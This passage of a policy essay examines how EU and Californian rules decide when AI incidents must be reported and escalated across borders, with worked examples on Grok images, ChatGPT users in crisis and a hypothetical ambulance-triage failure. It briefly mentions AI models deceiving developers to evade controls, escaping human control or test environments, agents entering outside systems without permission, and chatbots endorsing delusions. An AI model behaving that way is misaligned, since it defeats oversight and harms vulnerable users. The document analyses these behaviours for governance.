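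Adding the images together should solve the rest of the problem, but the two papers disagree on whether it did. In one passage, the total reaches level 4 or 5. In the detailed results, it reaches only level 3, because the upper levels describe tangible damage and the scale can't combine moderate harm to privacy, dignity and rights into one higher score. The incident escalated anyway because it had crossed borders, with regulators in twelve jurisdictions opening investigations. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

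So reach can catch a case that a badly calibrated harm scale misses, but it is less clear that it would have helped as a *reporting* threshold. The images were public and the outcry was worldwide, so regulators did not need a report to learn of the problem. They lacked information that only xAI, Grok's developer, had: the number of victims, the proportion of images showing children, how many requests Grok had refused, and what safety checks xAI had done before launch. A report would have been useful for providing these details, and the number of countries has no bearing on them.

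### ChatGPT users in a mental health crisis

The chatbot case has no starting date and no single cause. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. In the original source, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the 0.07% covers only possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an extreme, often reckless high). OpenAI reports separately that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

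ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Some users belong to both groups, so the total is between 1.2 million and 1.76 million. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures by early December 2026.

None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill without it, and some may have got good advice from it. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to find more real cases. Gomez and colleagues note that it is practically impossible to tell from one conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They suggest asking instead whether harm follows a particular pattern of conversation more often than usual.

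Article 3(49) works reasonably well for the worst single outcomes. If a chatbot probably contributed to one user's suicide, its provider has to report the death. But the law doesn't require anyone to report a doubling in the number of users in crisis, which might be the more useful warning.

The two-state test is also hard to apply with the available evidence. OpenAI does not break down its percentages by country, and most of the documented deaths and hospital stays come from American reporting. With so many users, it is hard to believe that only one member state is affected, but this is inferred from usage figures rather than from records of harm in particular countries.

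### When a cross-border test is always met

Gomez and colleagues call harm of this kind a "standing condition" because it continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. A cross-border test doesn't work for such harm because the test is always met. An official who checks every week whether chatbots are affecting vulnerable people in at least two member states will find every week that they are. If each finding triggers an alert, the other states will soon stop reading the alerts. If the official ignores the test for chatbots, a real deterioration will go unnoticed.

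An Anthropic study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Regulators would want to know about that increase, but they can't detect it with a threshold that was already met in 2024.

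The Grok images are a less clear example because they were an acute event on top of a standing harm. Gomez and Machado's summary for a general audience, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, lists non-consensual deepfakes among the standing harms. Such images existed before, and Fortune (2026) reported that the five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour. But Grok's output was about 85 times that and had a fairly clear start. The surge also subsided. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Most people would want an alert for such a surge even if they had got used to the standing harm.

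### Reporting a change in the rate

The proposed remedy is to agree on a baseline rate and report when the actual rate departs from it. Banks already do this for fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so they track losses and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, companies and regulators would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set the tolerances.

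Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users in the EU, and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week. The provider must report any week in which the rate exceeds 0.084%, which is 20% above this baseline. In the third week, the provider releases an update that makes the chatbot agree too readily with delusions.

| Week | Share of users | Number of users | Two-state test | Baseline rule |
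| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.070% | 35,000 | Met | No report |
| 2 | 0.073% | 36,500 | Met | No report |
| 3 | 0.091% | 45,500 | Met | Report |
| 4, after the provider withdraws the update | 0.069% | 34,500 | Met | No report |

A second tolerance could catch slower changes, such as a rate more than 10% above the baseline for four weeks in a row. The baseline should be a rate, not a head count. If the chatbot's user base grew by 50% and nothing else changed, the number of users in crisis would rise from 35,000 to 52,500 even though the product had not become more dangerous.

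The baseline should also cover the whole EU. Across 50 million users, chance would move the weekly number by only about half a percent. Malta would have about 64,000 of those users, of whom about 45 would show signs of a crisis in a normal week. If users' crises are independent of each other, Malta's number would exceed the tolerance by chance in about one week in ten. Separate baselines for 27 countries would therefore produce regular false alarms in the smallest ones.

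Measurement is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. In the example, if the provider's detector improved from finding 70% of real cases to finding 90%, the measured rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.09% and trigger a report even though the users had not changed. This would give companies a reason not to improve their detectors. The rule would need to let providers recalculate the baseline after a change in method, and the regulator would need to check that the change was genuine.

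Baselines can also make harm look normal. Under the rule in the example, 35,000 people a week in possible crisis would never trigger a report. A rival chatbot with three times the rate would get three times the allowance, so its rate could reach 0.252% before its provider had to report. If the baseline were reset every year, a steady rise of 9% a year would never exceed either tolerance, yet the rate would double in about eight years. A fixed ceiling for the whole industry would address both problems, but governments would have to decide how much of this harm is acceptable, which they seem reluctant to do.

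Companies may also be unable to supply the data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Automated counting needs fewer people, but someone still has to check that the counts are meaningful. Even so, a baseline is a much better trigger for standing conditions than a count of countries, because its result can change when the situation does.

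### Four causes of missed cases, checked against the law

Gomez and colleagues trace missed cases to four features of current rules, including the AI Act. Their explanation is mostly right, but they sometimes make the Act look worse than it is.

One cause is that rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see that its model has helped someone design a weapon and never learn what that person did next. This criticism is fair to Article 3(49) but less fair to the code of practice, whose cybersecurity tier does not require downstream damage. The shorter paper overlooks that tier when it names a clause in California's law as the only current trigger that works without confirmed harm. The companion paper does mention the tier.

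Rules can also miss cases by assessing each event alone. Article 3(49) is more flexible than the companion paper suggests. The paper says it defines a serious incident as a single event that causes enough harm by itself, but the article refers to "an incident or malfunction of an AI system", and one malfunction can have any number of victims. If xAI left out a safeguard and Grok then produced three million images, the missing safeguard is arguably one incident and the images are its consequences. The Commission's draft guidance even requires large scale for rights infringements, which makes sense only if the victims are counted together. Unlike EU financial law, however, the act has no rule on when separate failures count as one. It also doesn't require anyone to look for the same fault across several companies.

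A third problem is that companies can't apply some legal definitions in practice. The researchers give two examples from the act. They are right about the first, infringements of fundamental-rights law, because a company would have to know every relevant obligation and recognise a breach of it in its own data within days. The second, "serious harm to a person's health", is a weaker example. The researchers object that developers have no measurable threshold for seriousness, but the draft guidance offers one for high-risk systems, and it includes any hospital stay. A better definition would not solve the main difficulty, which is that a chatbot company seldom learns that a user is in hospital.

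The remaining cause is the standing condition, where harm is continuous and rules written for events don't fit it. Gomez and Machado list only three causes and leave this one out, but they still call for agreed baselines. The criticism of Article 73 holds up well here, because the article's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, and a condition that has existed for years has no such day. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large platforms such as X to assess their risks, including those from built-in AI, but only once a year, and Grok produced its millions of images in less than two weeks.

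The companion paper also makes an error that affects any comparison with cyber law. It says the two-day deadline in Article 73 applies only to irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the deadline also applies to widespread infringements, the act's cross-border category.

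## Using scale to decide who is alerted, not what is reported

The case for replacing the harm test with scale starts from the premise that authorities cannot examine every AI failure. They cannot investigate every failure, because an investigation can take months, but reading every report is much more feasible. Suppose AI companies in the EU sent 5,000 reports a year. If an official needed an hour to read each one and compare it with earlier reports, the work would require about three full-time staff. Investigating all 5,000 failures at 400 hours each would require about 1,250 staff. Authorities therefore have to choose which failures to investigate, but they can do so after the reports arrive.

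### What surplus reports cost

Existing schemes receive far more than 5,000 reports. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 personal data breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million medical device reports a year. Nobody could investigate all of these, but officials can search them for patterns.

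The quality of reports is a bigger worry than their number. The FDA warns that its device reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late or biased. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, convened 36 experts for a closed discussion, which it summarises in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026). Participants feared that purely compulsory schemes would produce poor reports, written only to comply, and that purely voluntary ones would miss serious harm. The summary recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. It reflects ideas with notable support among participants, so it is useful as expert opinion but does not measure how often either problem occurs.

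EU medical-device law limits the number of reports in two ways without raising the threshold. Once a manufacturer has identified the cause of a series of similar serious incidents, it can agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries instead of separate reports. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents, even if no single one would be reportable. AI law could copy both rules. The second closely resembles the baseline rule for ongoing harms, such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users.

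A rough calculation suggests that surplus reports cost little compared with missed cases. If 4,950 of the 5,000 reports are useless, and each costs the company €2,000 and the authority €100, the waste is about €10.4 million a year. The Dutch government has budgeted €11.3 billion for redress in the childcare benefits scandal. The surplus reports would therefore be worth their cost if they gave authorities roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing one failure on that scale.

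The calculation leaves out the possibility that an official overlooks the important report among the useless ones. It also assumes that somebody acts on a warning, which the Dutch tax office did not do for years. A scale threshold would solve neither problem, because it would have kept the Dutch case from being reported at all.

### Two decisions by two different people

The alternative is to let the company decide whether something bad has happened and let the authority decide how far the news should travel. It would work in three steps:

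1. A company reports if its AI system has led to one of the harms in Article 3(49), or if a listed event has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's unauthorised entry into an outside system. It sends one report to one authority and says where the system is in use.
2. That authority copies the report to the AI Office at once and has 24 hours to answer a few questions about scale.
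3. If the answers call for an alert, the authority warns the states that the same fault could affect. If not, it keeps the report where officials can match it with later ones.

EU data protection law already uses two thresholds in a similar way. A company must tell the regulator about a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but it must tell the affected people only if the risk is high. The regulator can overrule a company that decides not to tell the affected people.

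Under the three steps above, the company never has to judge whether Malta's hospitals are coping or whether 25 victims in Slovenia are "significant". The authority can put the first question to the health ministry and the second to the other states. If the authority gets the answer wrong, it sends an unnecessary email or delays a warning, but the report still exists, so somebody can correct the mistake.

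Authorities will still have blind spots. Gomez and Machado note that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any AI developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them. The receiving authority therefore also needs to accept information from outside the companies.

### How countries decide when to tell the WHO

Public health has worked this way for almost two decades. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, doctors report diseases to their own health authorities under national law. The national authority then decides whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It should assess urgent events within 48 hours, using a flowchart in Annex 2 that asks four questions:

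- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The questions don't apply to smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, and states must notify the WHO of even a single case. States must always apply the questions to a second group of diseases, including cholera and Ebola.

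A country can notify the WHO early without claiming that the world faces a crisis, because the WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee, whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared only eight emergencies between 2009 and the end of 2024.

The third question also differs from the EU's two-state test in a way that matters for AI, because it concerns the *risk* of spread rather than an impact that has already happened. A health official who waited for patients to appear in a second country would be too late to keep the disease out of that country.

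The first three questions need little change for AI. The fourth could become "does a state need outside help?", and a request from the affected state would count as a yes. The table applies the adapted questions to cases discussed earlier. Two yes answers again lead to an alert.

| Case | Serious? | Unusual? | Could it affect another state? | Help needed? | Alert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
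| Chatbot gives wrong opening hours in 20 states | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty triage update kills four in Germany; the provider has a customer in Malta | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dutch benefits model, if reported in 2013 | Yes | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steady level of psychological harm among chatbot users | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, every week |

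The Dutch case qualifies for an alert because a second country is not required. The test fails on the last row, in the same way as the two-state test. Health officials face a similar problem with seasonal flu, which they mostly follow through routine surveillance. For chatbots, the authority could likewise keep one permanent file and send a new alert only when the rate of harm departs from its baseline.

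### Which AI incidents should skip the questions?

Gomez and colleagues model part of their framework on the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Their own list consists of help with weapons of mass destruction, leaked model weights and loss of control. They justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm on the grounds that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual harm.

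The theft of model weights fits these conditions best. The thief can copy the weights in hours, the developer cannot recall them, and any later attack will probably happen on computers the developer does not know about. Signatories to the code of practice already have five days to report such a theft, but they report it only to the AI Office.

The other two entries need tighter wording. Chemistry students ask chatbots about toxic substances every day, so the first should require credible evidence that the model gave someone serious help towards a weapon. The second, "loss of control", could cover only agents that their developers cannot switch off, or any agent that leaves its test environment. The narrow definition would probably exclude every known case from 2026, while the broad one would have produced about seven alerts, few enough for all 27 governments to read easily.

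A second list, like the one that includes cholera, could name incidents that an authority must always assess using the questions. Deaths linked to a chatbot and discrimination by a system that decides on public benefits would be good candidates. These incidents need not trigger an international alert every time, but officials should have to consider who else might have the same problem before they close a case.

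### Where California's numbers apply

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses large numerical thresholds in only two of its four triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident". The thresholds come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from human control.

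| Trigger for a report | Must someone be hurt? | Do the numbers matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | Yes, or property must be damaged | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this | No | Indirectly, because the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

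Gomez and colleagues say the trigger for stolen weights includes property damage, but they cite the act's whistleblower chapter. Under the reporting chapter, the trigger requires death or bodily injury.

The mixture produces odd results. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report it. If a terrorist uses expert advice from the model to make a poison that kills 40 people, the duty to report is less certain, because the developer never lost control and fewer than 50 people died. A court might still decide that the attack *could* have killed more than 50 and that a catastrophic risk had therefore become real. But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue otherwise, and the rules should not leave room for that argument when 40 people have died.

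Gomez and colleagues also criticise the numbers for leaving out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. They are right that California would probably not require a report of such a breach. But lowering the numbers would not fix that by itself, because the two triggers without numbers require a death or a physical injury.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. This gives California two stages of a kind, but the second is at officials' discretion and has no scale test or deadline. The EU could usefully copy the 24-hour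 rule for imminent danger. The 50-person threshold would be a poor choice, even for escalation, because a warning is most useful while there are still few victims.

### Who in the EU would get the alert?

The AI Office is the obvious first recipient, since serious-incident reports already reach it or the rest of the Commission. For general-purpose models, the Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model, and ultimately have it restricted or withdrawn. Independent experts on the scientific panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect such a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. These powers cover what the Commission may do to a provider, but they don't cover how it should alert other states.

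The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, is less suited to emergencies. Uuk reports that it met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March. At that pace, it can discuss lessons from an incident but cannot coordinate a response to one that unfolds over a weekend. Its members could still supply the contact list for urgent alerts.

The EU has a better-developed alert route for AI incidents that are also cyber incidents. It runs through the national response teams and EU-CyCLONe, the network of cyber crisis authorities. An AI agent that breaks into hospital systems in three countries would clearly qualify. A triage model that runs without technical faults but ranks patients badly probably would not, because nobody has compromised the data or made the service unavailable.

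The Council of the European Union's Integrated Political Crisis Response sits above both. It covers emergencies of any kind, so it needs no special rule for AI. Before activating it, the presidency may use the Council's cyber blueprint to open a monitoring page where states and EU institutions exchange information about a possible crisis.

| Kind of AI incident | Most suitable recipient |
| --- | --- |
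| Fault in a product that several states use | AI Office and the national AI authorities concerned |
| Break-in or other cyber incident of possibly large scale | National response teams and EU-CyCLONe, with a copy to the AI Office |
| A state needs doctors, equipment or other practical help | The EU's civil protection mechanism |
| Incident that needs decisions by ministers | The Council presidency |

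The first row is the weak spot because no network comparable to EU-CyCLONe covers serious AI failures that involve no cyber incident and are too small to involve ministers. The welfare case, a biased hiring tool and a faulty triage model all belong in this row, and the AI Act's high-risk rules exist for these incidents.

### Plans for AI emergencies in 2026

The Future Society says incidents can "cascade into severe, society-wide crises" if nobody detects and learns from them in time. A paper by Nguyen (2025), which Gomez and colleagues cite, also separates incidents, emergencies and crises, and makes preparing for crises a goal of AI governance. A society-wide crisis need not involve more than one country. For example, an AI failure that stopped every pension payment in Greece could be a crisis without meeting the two-state test.

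The OECD's definition of an AI *disaster* comes much closer to the capacity test. It covers serious incidents that disrupt a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. According to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026), The Future Society's director, Nicolas Moës, used this definition in December 2025 when he warned that the coming year might be among the last in which such a disaster could be prevented. The OECD's wording would suit an early alert better than NIS2's, because "may test" is a lower bar than "exceeds" and a community can be smaller than a state.

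The Future Society proposes that governments set explicit thresholds for emergency powers, decide in advance who leads, and rehearse with companies. According to its summary, many organisations have never tested their response plans, and staff may have forgotten their training. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an online essay, says that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, also make recommendations for an AI crisis. Their institute, Chatham House, points out that institutions can activate protocols agreed in advance without waiting for consensus during the emergency.

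The EU published two relevant plans in 2026, but neither fills the gap. In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced nine actions, including a testing platform, faster repair of software flaws and an EU capacity to evaluate models from 2027. None of them sets rules for who must tell whom about an AI incident. The closest the plan comes to an emergency procedure is a promise of contingency measures in case a company or foreign government cuts off Europe's access to an advanced model.

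The second, broader plan is the "Emergency Security Protocol" that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed in September against threats such as cyberattacks, sabotage and drone incursions. *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage* (Martin, 2026) reports that a single member state could trigger it, after which all 27 governments would meet to coordinate a response. This is a sensible way to use the capacity test, since the state that needs help does not have to prove it. But a faulty hospital model is not obviously a security threat, and a meeting of 27 governments would be far too much for most AI incidents.

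### Would this just add another layer?

Officials have some reason to resist new procedures. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the existing AI rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. The Council's cyber blueprint also warns against creating sector-specific bodies that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work.

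The two-stage design does not need a new body, however, because companies already report and national authorities already notify the Commission. The EU would mainly have to add a set of questions, a deadline and a list of contacts. An official in Lisbon would still need a way to decide whether to call Ljubljana, even if Virkkunen is right that the Commission has enough power over the companies.

Delay is a more serious objection. Routing a warning to other states through a national authority can make it arrive later than if the company had sent it directly. The company should warn its own customers without waiting, and the authority should send alerts for incidents on the always-alert list without going through the questions. For all other incidents, the AI Office could send the alert itself if the national authority has not decided within 24 hours. This would cause some unnecessary alerts,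 but it would remove the authority's incentive to put off the decision.

An authority may also hold back a report deliberately. A government is reluctant to tell its neighbours that its own benefits agency has discriminated against thousands of families. Openness can also harm the country that reports, as has happened in public health. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

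Automatically copying reports to the AI Office is the best safeguard, because a national authority then cannot keep them to itself. The EU could also borrow a rule from the health regulations, under which the WHO may follow up reports from unofficial sources and the state concerned must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Under a similar rule, if a newspaper reported that a Dutch algorithm was singling out foreigners, the AI Office could ask the Dutch authority about it and expect an initial reply by the next day.

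But the central body can also hesitate. The WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and did not declare an international emergency until August. Its member states at least knew about the outbreak in the meantime, which is a good reason to send the alert before anyone decides how to classify the event.

An alert can leave out most of the secrets that companies may fear 27 authorities will leak. A hospital needs to know which version is faulty, what the errors look like and how to stop them, but it does not need the model's architecture. The Future Society's summary also suggests trusted intermediaries that would pass on anonymised information about incidents, as similar groups already do in cybersecurity. These would be useful for near misses but would work badly for a dangerous product, because customers have to recognise it and switch it off.

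Finally, an alert is useful only if someone can act on it. According to The Future Society's summary, reporting in general only documents incidents faster if there is no enforcement. The authority that receives an alert therefore needs the power to suspend a system quickly and staff who know how to use that power.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that in 2028, ambulance services in Portugal, Slovenia and Belgium use one company's AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. An update wrongly gives low priority to people who cannot breathe properly.

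| Time | What happens | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 06:00 | The update goes live in Portugal and Slovenia. Belgium has scheduled it for Wednesday. | Nobody |
| 11:00 | A man in Porto dies after waiting 70 minutes for an ambulance. Staff notice the strange ranking and start sorting calls by hand. | The Porto dispatch centre |
| 12:00 | The dispatch centre reports the death. | The provider and the Portuguese authority |
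| 15:00 | The provider reproduces the error. It informs the authority, saves a copy of the faulty version and withdraws the update. It also emails its customers, but the Slovenian service runs the software on its own servers and nobody there reads the email. | Customers in Portugal and Belgium |
| 16:00 | The provider files a first report. It lists the three countries and leaves the total number of victims blank. | The Portuguese authority, with an automatic copy to the AI Office |
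| 18:00 | A Portuguese official answers the four questions. The harm is serious and could affect another state, so the answer is an alert. | The Belgian and Slovenian authorities |
| 18:30 | The Slovenian authority phones the ambulance service, which switches the system off. Belgium cancels its update. | Both ambulance services |
| 21:00 | Slovenia finds eleven delayed calls and one patient in intensive care. It says it can cope without help. | Portugal and the AI Office |
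| Wednesday, 12:00 | The provider discovers that an intruder had tampered with the update. | The national response teams, which advise EU-CyCLONe that the incident may be large-scale |
| 15:00 | The Council presidency opens a monitoring page but does not activate the crisis arrangements. | All member states |
| Friday, 12:00 | No new cases have appeared. The AI Office closes the alert and circulates a description of the fault. | All member states |

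If scale had been the reporting threshold, the provider would not have had to report anything on Tuesday afternoon, because it knew of one death in one country and Portugal was coping. The Slovenian cases would have met the two-state test, but people found them because of the alert.

Under the present harm test, the provider would have had to report the death, but could have taken up to ten days if it needed that long to establish a likely link. Portugal would then have had to notify the Commission, and it is unclear who would have had to tell Slovenia.

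The intruder's involvement changes who handles the incident on Wednesday but doesn't affect the first alert. If the update had just contained a programming error, EU-CyCLONe would probably have had no role, and the AI Office would have had to coordinate the three countries alone.

The timetable also assumes that an official is at work at six in the evening. If the Portuguese authority closes at five and reopens at nine the next morning, the Slovenian ambulance service keeps using the faulty ranking for another fifteen hours.
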